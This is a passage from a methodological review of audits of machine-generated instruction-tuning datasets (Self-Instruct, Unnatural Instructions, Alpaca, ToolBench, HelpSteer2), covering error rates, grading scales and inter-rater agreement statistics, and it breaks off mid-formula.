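The sampling error is about seven percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 47% to 61%. Strictly, that range applies to a typical instruction rather than a typical example, because Wang and colleagues drew instructions first, which gives less weight to examples that share an instruction with several others.

Rating errors are harder to allow for. Only one person graded the sample, so there is no figure for grader agreement, and some published examples suggest that this person could be lenient. One example that passed on all three counts explains how to tie shoelaces to a beginner. The directions are to make a loop, pass the other end through it, wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the loose end, which wouldn't teach anyone to tie a shoe. Another example is a request for a story built from a list of words, but the list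 is missing. The grader failed the input but passed the output, a long story about people who move to another planet, even though it couldn't have been built from the missing list.

If this grader passed a fifth of the faulty examples and never failed a good one, the true share of faulty examples would be 57.5% instead of 46%. Having a second person grade the same examples would have given some idea of how often the first passed faulty ones.

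In the dataset's notes, reproduced by the open-source directory Ecosyste.ms, Wang and colleagues warn that 46% of the examples may have problems. They ask users to treat the data with caution and to propose better filters.

### Grading the trained models from A to D

Wang and colleagues used their four-level scale only to grade trained models' responses to 252 new instructions, not to grade the training examples. The instructions covered areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. The table gives their definition of each grade and an example of a response that received it, written by GPT-3 after Self-Instruct training.

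| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Valid and satisfying | Five sensible tips for staying calm during a class presentation |
| B | Acceptable, but with minor errors or imperfections | "Thank God, I made it", as an example of what people say when someone arrives safely |
| C | Relevant and responsive to the instruction, but with significant errors in the content | An outline for a blog post on last-minute gifts that consists of "Introduction", "List of Gift Ideas" and "Conclusion" |
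| D | Irrelevant or completely invalid, including repetition of the input | "David wears a hat every day", when the task was to turn that sentence into an alliteration |

Two of the authors who had written the 252 instructions graded all the responses. They agreed on standards, then worked separately. For each instruction they saw the input, a reference answer and the models' responses in random order. They did not see the models' names, which was a sensible precaution because they had a stake in the result.

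A published screenshot of the grading sheet shows how the scale worked in practice. The instruction asks for the original wording of a famous saying, and the input is "two things are infinite". The reference answer is "The universe and human stupidity; and I'm not sure about the universe", which people often attribute to Albert Einstein. Six responses are visible:

- One A went to a nearly complete version that kept the doubt about the universe.
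- The other A went to "The universe and human stupidity are both infinite", with Einstein's name attached.
- Two models answered "the universe and human stupidity" and nothing more, and both got a B. So did a third that added Einstein's name.
- The C went to a response that began with the same words and then repeated an unrelated quotation about schooling over and over.

The C fits the definition closely, and identical responses reassuringly got identical grades. The second A is harder to defend because the instruction asks for the original quote, and this response leaves out the joke just as the B responses do. Another careful grader could easily have given it a B. Hiding the models' names also has limits, since a researcher who knows the models might guess which one tends to run on like the C response.

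Cohen's kappa between the two graders was 0.58 on the four grades and rose to 0.75 when Wang and colleagues merged A with B and C with D. Many of the disagreements were therefore between A and B or between C and D, and the graders were more consistent about whether a response was acceptable. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.81, but one grader could still have been stricter throughout. The appendix that reports these figures doesn't include the table of paired grades, so readers can't calculate a weighted kappa or the agreement on A versus the other grades.

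Strangers using the same definitions would probably agree less, because the two graders were collaborators who had settled their standards together, and a short written definition doesn't convey everything they discussed. The responses also came from models of very different strength. The original GPT-3 could hardly follow instructions, while the later versions of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, did well. Graders agree more easily when many responses are plainly bad and many plainly good than when all are middling.

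The published results use one evaluator's grades, though Wang and colleagues report that the other evaluator's grades show the same trends. When A and B are counted as acceptable, GPT-3 with Self-Instruct training came within 5 percentage points of the first version of InstructGPT. With 252 instructions, 5 points is about 13 responses, so a grader who drew the line between B and C slightly differently could have noticeably widened or narrowed the gap. The improvement over the original GPT-3 was far too large to depend on such borderline cases.

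### A similar audit of Unnatural Instructions

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, began with even less human writing. They took 15 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of research tasks with human-written instructions. They showed three at a time to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, and had it write a fourth. The model generated instructions and inputs with some randomness, for variety, and then outputs without randomness, for accuracy. The filters removed only incomplete examples, copies of the prompt and duplicates. This produced 68,478 examples, and rewording the instructions brought the total to 240,670.

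Honovich and colleagues then checked 200 of the original examples and found 113 (56.5%) correct. Of the other 87, nine had incomprehensible instructions, 35 had inputs that did not match the task, and 43 had wrong outputs. They do not report how many people checked the examples or how well the checkers agreed.

The shares of wrong outputs, 21.5% in Unnatural Instructions and 42% in Self-Instruct, are not directly comparable, because Honovich and colleagues put each faulty example under a single heading, whereas the Self-Instruct grader judged all three parts of every example. A fairer comparison uses only examples with a sound instruction and a suitable input. Unnatural Instructions had 156 of these, and 72% of them had a correct output. The exact figure for Self-Instruct isn't available, but the published percentages put it between 68% and 76%. As far as samples of this size can show, the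 original GPT-3 answered its own well-formed tasks about as reliably as the tuned version did, although the tasks may have differed in difficulty.

Some individual grades are debatable here too. One instruction is to decide whether a statement is true or false. For the statement "Santa Claus lives at the North Pole", the model's output is "False", which Honovich and colleagues list as incorrect. The statement is true within the story of Santa Claus, but a grader who took the question literally would have passed the output, because someone who doesn't exist has no address. Whether the error is in the data or in the grade depends on how one reads the question.

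### Can a model learn from faulty examples?

Both groups argued that faulty examples are still worth training on. Wang and colleagues point out that most of them have the right format or are partly correct. Honovich and colleagues describe a puzzle whose instruction refers to a given list of countries and their capitals, along with clues. They counted the example as incorrect because the input contains no list, only the clue "This capital city is on two different continents". They still consider it informative because the output, "Istanbul, Turkey", fits the clue, as Istanbul lies in both Europe and Asia. They do not mention that Turkey's capital is Ankara, so a model trained on this example could learn how to answer a riddle but also pick up a false fact.

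The main evidence is how well the trained models did. Honovich and colleagues trained one copy of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, on 64,000 of their examples and another, in the same way, on 64,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions. The table gives scores on held-out tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, six other language tasks (T0), a set of difficult problems (BIG-bench Hard, in its original format) and a test of elementary language skills (LMentry).

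| Training data | Super-Natural Instructions | T0 | BIG-bench Hard | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, 64,000 examples | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions, 64,000 examples | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions with rewordings, 240,670 examples | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 50.7 |

The machine-written data did better on three of the four tests and slightly worse on the one whose tasks most resemble the human-written data. On a second version of BIG-bench Hard, which presents the problems as questions, the two scored almost the same. The machine-written examples cost about two cents each, compared with an assumed 50 cents for human ones.

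Wang and colleagues found a larger gain. On 119 held-out tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, Self-Instruct training raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score against the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the first InstructGPT's 40.8. Adding the Self-Instruct data to human-written training data from that collection raised the score slightly, from 49.5 to 51.6.

These results show that a dataset can be very useful even when nearly half its examples are faulty. It is unclear whether the faulty examples contributed anything, because neither comparison includes a version of the same dataset without them. If the audit is about right, roughly 36,000 of Honovich and colleagues' 64,000 examples were correct. Honovich and colleagues also found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. On that pattern, the correct examples alone would give most of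 the performance of the full set, even if the model learned nothing from the rest. The comparison with human-written data doesn't isolate the effect of errors either. The human-written data was probably more accurate, but its inputs were less varied, and the machine-written data's variety may have made up for its errors.

The original GPT-3 scored low because, according to Wang and colleagues, it usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. Training on an example with a wrong answer can still teach a model to answer the question and then stop. Part of the jump from 6.8 to 39.9 probably came from learning this.

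An experiment in *Unnatural Instructions* shows how poor outputs harm a model trained on them. Honovich and colleagues trained T5 on sets of 2,000 examples written by different models and tested it on tasks from Super-Natural Instructions. T5 scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote the instructions, inputs and outputs. The score fell to 44.2 when the original GPT-3 wrote only the instructions and inputs, and to 4.1 when it wrote the outputs as well. Those outputs often began with the correct answer and then drifted into repetition or irrelevant text.

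The 4.1 is surprising next to Self-Instruct, since the original GPT-3 wrote all of Self-Instruct's outputs too. The prompts probably explain the difference. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 complete examples, including outputs, and cut off its text when it started on a new task. Honovich and colleagues gave it only the task and the word "Output:", so it had no example of a finished answer to follow. The kind of fault therefore matters as much as the number of faults, because a page of repetition after a correct answer can ruin this sort of benchmark score, while a wrong date at the end of a well-formed answer may do little harm.

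In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues only conjectured that improving the data would help. They tested this for the May 2023 revision by having a stronger model rewrite the outputs and then training GPT-3 again. They kept the instructions and inputs, including inputs that did not suit their instructions. Performance rose by 10%. Although the noisy data had still worked, the faults in the original outputs had evidently held the model back. Fewer mistakes may not explain the whole gain, because the stronger model may also have written fuller and clearer answers.

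A later paper with the same lead author, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), reported less encouraging results for both datasets. The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model separately on each of twelve instruction datasets. Training on Self-Instruct lowered its scores on all five benchmarks that were also run on the original model. General knowledge fell from 42.3 to 30.4 and programming from 28.6 to 12.5. Unnatural Instructions raised general knowledge to 46.4 but lowered the other four scores. Three of the five benchmarks included worked examples in the prompt, which already demonstrate the answer format. Training that mainly teaches format therefore helps less on those benchmarks, and its drawbacks are easier to see.

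Wrong answers can't be the only drawback, because training on the human-written Super-Natural Instructions lowered the programming score almost as far, to 12.9, and lowered the BIG-bench Hard score from 39.3 to 4.5. All three datasets have short outputs, averaging between 24 and 39 tokens, and a model that learns to answer briefly may stop working through problems step by step.

The same comparison includes something close to a second test of rewritten outputs. Stanford researchers made the Alpaca dataset with a variant of the Self-Instruct method, and another version pairs its instructions with outputs from GPT-4. The GPT-4 version gave better scores on four of the five benchmarks, but on questions in several languages the score fell from 31.1 to 23.5. Its outputs were also about two and a half times as long, so again accuracy was not the only difference. Researchers later ran an experiment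 that changed only correctness, which is necessary to separate the effect of wrong answers from that of length and style.

### Later uses of the audit and the scale

Other researchers soon borrowed the four-level scale, and some applied it to training examples as well as to models' responses. *LaMini-LM* (2023) used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to produce 2.58 million examples. Eight outside experts graded 400 examples from each part of the dataset on a scale from A to D. They rated most of the examples highly but found that the model often gave wrong answers to certain kinds of instruction, including those it had written about an assigned topic.

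The same eight experts graded trained models' responses to 114 of Wang and colleagues' 252 instructions. Each expert graded every model's responses to about 15 instructions, so a strict expert was equally strict with all the models, which keeps the comparison fair. But with about 15 instructions each, the experts had almost no instructions in common, too few to measure how well they agreed.

Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE-AF*, repeated both the audit and the A-to-D grading with smaller, openly available models. They started from the same 175 tasks and had each of three models write 15,000 instructions. Before a model wrote the inputs and outputs, they trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and an automatic score rewards the better ones. The score was

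r = 0.0078 × Rew − 0.4421 × Und + 0.3212 × Nat + 0.1520 × Coh − 0.0274,

where Rew is the verdict of a small model trained to predict human preferences, and Und, Nat and Coh are automatic ratings of how understandable, natural and coherent the text is. The minus sign before Und means that text lost points for being easy to understand, which Roy and colleagues explain by treating that rating as a measure of complexity. No part of the formula compares an output with a correct answer.

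For the audit, they used the questions from Self-Instruct on 100 examples per model. The table sets their results beside the original ones.

| | Self-Instruct: GPT-3 | REFINE-AF: LLaMA 2 7B | REFINE-AF: LLaMA 2 13B | REFINE-AF: Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid instruction | 92% | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Suitable input | 79% | 81% | 83% | 76% |
| Correct output | 58% | 58% | 65% | 64% |

Each of the newer output figures has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so even the 65% is not clearly better than GPT-3's 58%. The two studies also used different graders, and a difference in strictness could easily produce a gap of that size. Roy and colleagues did not audit examples written by the same small models without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the table whether the extra training reduced errors.

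On the 119 held-out tasks, their method scored only slightly higher on ROUGE-L than plain Self-Instruct on the same models. The score rose from 6.04 to 6.16 for the smaller LLaMA 2 and by similar amounts for the other two models. All these scores are close to the 6.8 that Wang and colleagues recorded for GPT-3 before any instruction tuning, although differences in how the two groups ran the test may partly explain this.

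Roy and colleagues graded the models' responses to the 252 instructions themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one, and gave more A grades to their own method. Their published examples show that C and D can be as hard to tell apart as A and B. One instruction was to classify a tweet as "event", "demo" or "news", and a model trained with plain Self-Instruct answered "Positive". Roy and colleagues gave this a C, presumably because the model at least classified the tweet. But "Positive" is not one of the three options, so a grader could reasonably have called the answer invalid and given it a D.

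## Finding and correcting errors by hand, 2023 to 2024

The audits of December 2022 estimated how many machine-written examples were wrong, but left the faulty ones in the data. From March 2023, volunteers and researchers looked for particular faults and repaired them. To repair an example, they needed to know what was wrong with it, which a single grade doesn't show.

### Alpaca and its volunteer cleaners

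For *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford had a language model write 52,000 training examples for less than $500. They followed the Self-Instruct method and started from the same 175 human-written tasks, but replaced the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that could already follow instructions. According to the project notes on GitLink's *stanford alpaca* page, they also simplified the method by having the model write 20 instructions at a time, with one example for each, and by dropping the separate procedure for classification tasks.

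The team then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on the data to produce Alpaca. Five student authors compared Alpaca's responses with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model wrote which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The announcement includes no audit of the training examples themselves.

Eight days after the release, the engineer Gene Ruebsamen opened AlpacaDataCleaned, a public project to correct the dataset. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* page lists 11 contributors and 175 sets of changes, 119 of them by Ruebsamen. The volunteers corrected some examples by hand and others in bulk with regular expressions (search patterns for text). Regular expressions can easily find empty outputs or inconsistent formats, but Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *CoachLM* that regular expressions can't reliably detect irrelevant responses or instructions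 that nobody could carry out.

*DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of Alpaca's faults. One output correctly adds 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 to get 34, but then divides wrongly and gives the mean as 6.4 instead of 6.8. Another summarises a newspaper article when the input supplies only a web address, which a text-only model cannot open. A third reports a mean income of $50,000 when the input is only "Dataset of 500 people with the variable 'income'".

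### Three experts and 300 pairs

Weber-Genzel and colleagues needed a set of known errors to test automatic error-detection software. They took 300 Alpaca examples that were absent from the cleaned dataset and paired each with the cleaned example closest to it in wording. Without knowing which dataset each example came from, three of the authors judged whether one example in each pair was clearly better because the other contained an error. They worked separately, then discussed the pairs together, and recorded an error only when all three agreed. Under their guidelines, doubtful cases and matters of taste counted as ties.

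This produced 146 examples with errors and 173 without. The authors sorted the errors into six categories. The table shows how many of the 146 fell into each, with an example.

| Category | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | 13 | The instruction asks for a flow chart of how a web browser works, and the output is empty |
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | 14 | The average of 10, 12 and 15 is "12.67" (it is 12.33) |
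| Noise | 77 | The input to an essay task is the phrase "No input required." |
| Underspecified input | 13 | The task is to summarise an article in a tweet, the input is "The article", and the output describes the rescue of 63 bears |
| Model-modality mismatch | 29 | The task is to use a photo in a marketing campaign, but the model can only read text |
| Formatting | 0 | Words run together, as in "togotothe" (from Super-Natural Instructions) |

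More than half of the errors were noise, much of which a search pattern could remove. Neither that share nor the count of 146 errors can be generalized to Alpaca as a whole, because the 300 examples were ones that the volunteers had already changed or removed, relying partly on search patterns.

The guidelines told the graders to pick the better example in each pair even if both were poor, so some of the 173 "error-free" examples may only be less bad than the ones they were paired with.

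Weber-Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that the grading was hard. The experts sometimes missed crucial details, revised their grades during the discussion, and in some cases disagreed substantially about what counts as an error. The researchers therefore preferred discussion to a majority vote, in which two people who overlook the same detail would outvote the one who noticed it. But the final grades were no longer independent after the discussion, so the researchers could not reliably estimate agreement. They could have avoided this by saving each expert's first grades and calculating kappa from those.

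The guidelines also contain an error of this kind. They illustrate factual correctness with a request for the most popular song released in 2020 so far. The answer "Blinding Lights" counts as acceptable and "The Box" as clearly wrong, because it came out in 2019. "Blinding Lights" also came out in 2019, so a grader who followed the example would wrongly accept it.

A grade can also depend on which part of an output the grader considers most important. In one example, the instruction is to find the greatest common factor of three numbers, and the input is "2, 4, 2008". The output is "The greatest common factor of 2, 4, and 8 is 2." Weber-Genzel and colleagues class this as a failure to follow the instruction because it changes 2008 to 8. The answer is still correct for the original numbers, so a grader who checked only the final answer would pass it.

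### Ranking examples by how well a model predicts them

Three people could not discuss 52,000 examples, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour during training could direct them to the likely errors. As a model trains, it assigns a probability to each token of every output. A wrong output should be harder to predict than a right one, at least until the model has memorised it. The researchers turned these probabilities into four scores, with higher values meaning that an error is more likely:

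- **Perplexity** is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it rises when the model finds the output surprising.
- **Mean token probability** is the ordinary average of the probabilities, with a minus sign.
- **Minimum token probability** uses only the least expected token, again with a minus sign.
- **Area under the margin** takes the probability of the most likely alternative to each token, subtracts the probability of the actual token, and averages the differences.

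The formula for mean token probability is

P_μ = −(1/E) Σₑ (1/L) Σₗ pₑ,ₗ,

where pₑ,ₗ is the probability of token l during training pass e, L is the number of tokens in the output and E is the number of passes. All four scores average over the passes.

Suppose an output has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 in a single pass. The mean score is −0.6, the minimum score is −0.1 and perplexity is about 2.2. If the third probability falls to 0.001, perhaps because the token belongs to a rare name, perplexity rises to about 6.9 but the mean score moves only to −0.575. Mean token probability is therefore less likely than perplexity to flag a sound output because of one unusual word.

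The researchers tested the scores on three datasets with four sizes of T5. They inserted errors into the first, P3, for example by swapping outputs between examples. The second contained errors that reviewers had corrected while building Super-Natural Instructions, and the third was the Alpaca set. They measured average precision, which is 100% if every error ranks above every sound example. A random order scores about the same as the share of errors in the set.

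Mean token probability gave the best result on each dataset. The table shows its average precision by number of model parameters.

| | Random order | 60 million | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3, inserted errors | 50.0 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 77.4 | 66.0 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 34.9 | 30.3 | 42.4 | 48.1 | 38.9 |
| Alpaca | 45.1 | 55.4 | 51.9 | 48.9 | 53.1 |

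Larger models were not consistently better. The smallest did best on two datasets but worse than a random order on the third. The largest model may have done worse because it memorised wrong outputs sooner, after which they no longer looked surprising. Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommend starting with the 220-million-parameter model, which had the highest average. To find the best size for a new dataset, researchers would need a set of known errors, which they rarely have.

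On Alpaca, the best score was only ten points above random, which is enough to help people find errors sooner but not to justify deleting examples automatically. Its average precision was 55.7 on factual errors, against 29.8 for a random order, but 49.8 on noise, against 48.4. The score therefore complements search patterns, which find noise easily but rarely find wrong facts. This comparison is tentative because the set contained only 14 factual errors.

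Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of whether errors harm a trained model. They trained one copy of the 3-billion-parameter T5 on 6,985 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, about 8% of them wrong, and a second copy on the same set with the errors corrected. ROUGE-L scores on held-out tasks were 35.7 with the errors and 35.9 without. The model trained with the errors also gave right answers to questions that had wrong answers in its training data.

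They found the opposite with T0, which other researchers had trained on P3. One of P3's question templates, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, had an empty output every time it appeared, and T0 gives an empty answer whenever it receives that template. Many right answers can outweigh occasional wrong ones, but T0's training data had no correct outputs for this template. This fits Reidsma and Carletta's earlier finding that scattered errors harm models less than errors that follow a pattern.

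### An audit of tool-use data

In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) audited examples that teach models to use outside software. Each example pairs a user's request with a sequence of calls to functions such as a weather lookup. They examined two datasets made with ChatGPT, ToolBench (125,000 training examples) and ToolAlpaca (4,200).

In the audit, people rated specificity and coherence from 1 to 3 and answered yes or no for the other four criteria. Iskander and colleagues then had ChatGPT check every example, answering yes or no for all six. The table shows the share of training examples that failed these automatic checks.

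| Criterion | Human rating | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity: the request includes the necessary details | 1 to 3 | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Coherence: the parts of the request belong together | 1 to 3 | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Solvability: the available functions can do the job | Yes/no | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Parameter alignment: the calls use the right values from the request | Yes/no | 47.9% | 33.1% |
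| Sufficiency: the calls cover everything in the request | Yes/no | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Minimality: there are no unnecessary calls | Yes/no | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| At least one failure | | 84.0% | 44.8% |

These failures vary widely in seriousness. In one example, the user asks for details of basketball players and then for a random Chuck Norris joke. The request fails on coherence, but a model could still learn to make the correct calls from it. In another, the user asks for the coordinates of "a specific location" without naming one, and the call looks up San Francisco, which teaches a model to invent details the user left out.

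Using both kinds of rating makes sense, because a request can be more or less specific, whereas a function is usually either available or not. But filtering means keeping or discarding each example, so someone has to decide whether a score of 2 passes, and the error rate depends on that choice.

The authors did the human grading. They graded the same 20 examples and discussed their differences, then divided up the rest of a sample of 50 from each dataset. Average kappa was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 20 examples. If a fifth of the requests were unsolvable, a kappa of 0.41 between two graders would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.95. The paper reports no kappa for the three function-call criteria, two of which had the highest failure rates in ToolBench.

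When Iskander and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT whether a request was specific, its answers matched human judgments on only 54% of the ToolBench sample. Agreement rose to 74% when they had it extract the value of each required detail and failed the request if any was missing. When all six criteria were combined, the checks matched human judgments on 86% of the ToolBench sample and caught 95% of the examples that people had marked faulty.

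The 86% agreement between the automatic checks and people is about what a checker would achieve by rejecting every example. The published percentages imply that people found between 41 and 44 of the 50 examples faulty, so rejecting everything would have matched their judgments on 82% to 88% of the examples. The automatic checks missed two faulty examples and wrongly rejected five of the six to nine sound ones.

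The sample also seems unlike the rest of ToolBench. The published figures for specificity imply that the check failed 30 of the 50 sampled requests, or 60%, but it failed only 20.4% of the full dataset. Chance alone can't plausibly explain a gap that large. If faults are rarer in the full dataset, sound examples will make up a larger share of the check's rejections there than in the sample.

Filtering with the checks still helped. Iskander and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different selections from ToolBench and measured how many of 420 test requests it fulfilled.

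| Training data | Examples | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 10,000 | 35% |
| Passed the three checks on the request | 10,000 | 49% |
| Passed all six checks | 10,000 | 52% |
| Unfiltered data from the original ToolBench model | 73,000 | 45% |

The study compared the filtered data with a random selection of the same size, which the 2022 studies had not done, and the 17-point gain is well beyond sampling error. On ToolAlpaca, 2,000 filtered examples gave 54%, against 48% for a random selection, but with only 100 test requests that difference could easily be due to chance. Two features of the ToolBench test may have favoured the filtered data. ChatGPT judged both the training examples and the results, so it could have made the same errors in both. The authors had also rewritten or removed test requests that failed their criteria for specificity, coherence and solvability,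 which made the test more like the filtered data.

### Overall grades and lists of faults

Iskander and colleagues used the criteria to repair the test requests as well as to filter the training data. One request was for classic films for a family evening, a playlist of soundtracks and the latest versions of three programming languages. The first two parts were too vague for the available functions, and the third was unrelated to the others. In the rewritten request, someone learning to program asks for videos about C++ and gives the address of a video to download. A grade of 1 out of 3 would have marked the original for removal, but an editor could not have told from it what to change. Some requests could not be repaired, and the graders discarded 37.7% of the 674 they reviewed.

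For *CoachLM*, Liu and colleagues hired 17 language experts to examine 6,000 Alpaca examples. The experts set aside 1,088, mostly because key content was missing or the subject was too specialised, and revised 2,301 of the remaining 4,912 (46.8%). They scored instructions and responses from 0 to 100 using nine criteria. A response with a basic flaw, such as a factual error or poor structure, could score no more than 80, and higher scores required qualities such as rich detail and a warm tone.

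The 46.8% is close to the share of faulty examples in Self-Instruct, but treating it as an error rate would badly overstate how often Alpaca's answers were false. Among the revised responses, 43.7% mainly needed more detail or explanation, and 23.3% needed a better layout or tone. Only 6.7% mainly needed corrections to facts, calculations or common sense. Another 24.5% needed rewriting to make them fluent, relevant or logical, and some of those were no doubt wrong too.

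Different data needs different repairs, as a comparison of datasets in *DoG-Instruct* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates. The researchers checked 50 examples from each dataset to see whether the response followed the instruction, whether it contained factual errors and whether the text was fluent. GPT-4 wrote the responses in Alpaca-GPT-4 from scratch. The responses in LongForm and Humpback are human-written documents, and a model wrote instructions to fit them. For DoG-Instruct, the researchers' own dataset, a model rewrote parts of such documents as instructions and responses.

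| Dataset | Follows the instruction | Contains factual errors | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | 94% | 22% | 92% |
| LongForm | 76% | 14% | 84% |
| Humpback (unofficial copy) | 48% | 12% | 62% |
| DoG-Instruct | 96% | 12% | 96% |

Alpaca-GPT-4 mainly needs fact-checking, while Humpback needs responses that fit its instructions, a difference that a single average would hide. The factual figures are rough, because 22% and 12% of 50 are only 11 and 6 examples. Chen and colleagues say the whole evaluation took about eight hours. They probably missed some errors, since that leaves roughly a minute and a half for each of the 300 examples, including time to look up evidence.

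Some faults can be repaired in more than one way. Weber-Genzel and colleagues class a missing article as underspecified input and a web address given in its place as a modality mismatch. An editor can repair either one by pasting in the article or by changing the output to a request for it. The second repair teaches a model to ask for missing material, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues think it should do.

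Detailed repair is also slow. Liu and colleagues' experts spent 129 person-days on their 6,000 examples, and at that rate all of Alpaca would take about 1,100. Putting the revised examples back into the dataset improved the trained model's win rates by an average of 8.4%. Some of that gain may come from fuller answers rather than fewer mistakes, since adding detail was the most common revision.

AI agents can now do much of this work in bulk. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted a set of about 40,000 tool-use examples and had seven models, working as agents, try to clean it. The agents could filter or repair examples with code and a smaller model, but could not read the examples one by one. A small model trained on randomly selected corrupted data scored 55.2 on a hidden test. Trained on data the agents had cleaned, it scored between 57.3 and 59.4, compared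 with 60.2 for clean data. The agents recovered between about 40% and 85% of the score lost to corruption. Natural errors may be harder to clean up than inserted ones. In the Donkii tests, the best automatic score beat a random order by 34 points on inserted errors but by only 10 on the errors in Alpaca.

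## Other rating scales and why graders disagree, 2022 to 2026

Self-Instruct's four-level scale gives each response one overall grade. From 2023, larger projects tried scales with more points, separate grades for different qualities, and direct comparisons of two responses. These projects mostly graded conversational replies rather than entries in a finished training set, but their graders faced the same choices and disagreed for the same reasons.

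### Three scales and their graders

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, had the most graders. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked 161,443 messages in 35 languages. People wrote about 95% of the messages, and models wrote the rest. The volunteers used five-point scales with labels only at the two ends, so each volunteer had to decide what a 2 or a 4 meant. The scales ran from low to high quality, ordinary to creative, serious to humorous, rude to polite, and violent to harmless.

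"Quality" meant following the project's guidelines, with accuracy and helpfulness first. Three volunteers reviewed each reply. They prepared by reading the guidelines, which told them to look up facts and to skip a reply if they could not tell whether it was accurate. This rule removes the least certain people's grades from the hardest replies, so the remaining grades may look more consistent than they should. Kilcher and colleagues give no agreement coefficient.

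In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta evaluated its chat models by having graders compare two models' responses to the same prompt on a seven-point scale. The options were "A is much better", "A is better", "A is slightly better", "About the same" and the same three for B. Because the scale measures only the difference between two responses, "about the same" can describe two excellent answers or two useless ones. Three people judged each pair, and earlier trials with five had made no significant difference to the results. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models compared. It was lowest for closely matched models, such as the largest Llama 2 and ChatGPT, and highest when one model was clearly better.

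For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA collected five separate grades from 0 to 4 for each response, plus a pass or fail for safety. About 1,000 graders in the United States did the work through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. At least three people graded each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The guidelines describe every point on every scale. The table paraphrases two of them.

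| Grade | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request | Complete and accurate, with nothing misleading |
| 3 | Mostly helpful, with room for improvement | Mostly accurate; a little is missing, but nothing is misleading |
| 2 | Partly helpful, but misses the user's overall goal in some way | A mix of right and wrong |
| 1 | Borderline unhelpful, but still of some small use | Mostly wrong or incomplete |
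| 0 | No use at all | Entirely wrong, or irrelevant |

The other three scales measure coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last two describe style, so a 4 for verbosity means a response is long-winded for its prompt.

One example reply in the guidelines blames eczema on a tainted body and soul and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. It gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, a difference that a single grade would not show. It also gets 1 for helpfulness, though another careful grader could easily have chosen 0, because describing every point on the scale reduces the room for interpretation but doesn't eliminate it.

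### Agreement after removing disagreement

Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa at three stages.

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

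Some of the rise between the first two columns probably reflects better grading. The team settled unclear points in the guidelines, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation, and at least two people reviewed every grade. But the team also removed graders who often disagreed with others, and when a response had up to five grades, it kept only the three closest. Finally, it dropped prompts where graders still differed by more than two points on the helpfulness of either response, about 10% of the data. Overall, the team discarded about half of all grades.

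Discarding responses that graders disagree on raises kappa even if nobody grades any better. Suppose two people choose grades from 0 to 4 at random, so their quadratic kappa is 0. Deleting every response on which they differ by more than two points removes 24% of the responses and raises kappa for the rest to 0.50. The last column of the table shows signs of this effect. The final step used only the helpfulness grades, and it raised kappa for helpfulness and for correctness, which is almost the same grade here (their correlation is 0.94). Kappa for the other three grades barely changed.

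### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The agreement figures of 0.79 for HelpSteer2 and 0.55 for Llama 2 do not show that HelpSteer2's graders agreed better, because the first is a kappa from filtered grades of single responses and the second is an AC2 from comparisons. The two statistics can differ enormously even when computed from identical grades.

AC2 is the version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, as weighted kappa does. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), which applies it to five-point ratings, notes that its chance term comes from a model in which graders guess only occasionally. The formula for that term is

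Aₑ = [Σ w / q(q − 1)] × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ),

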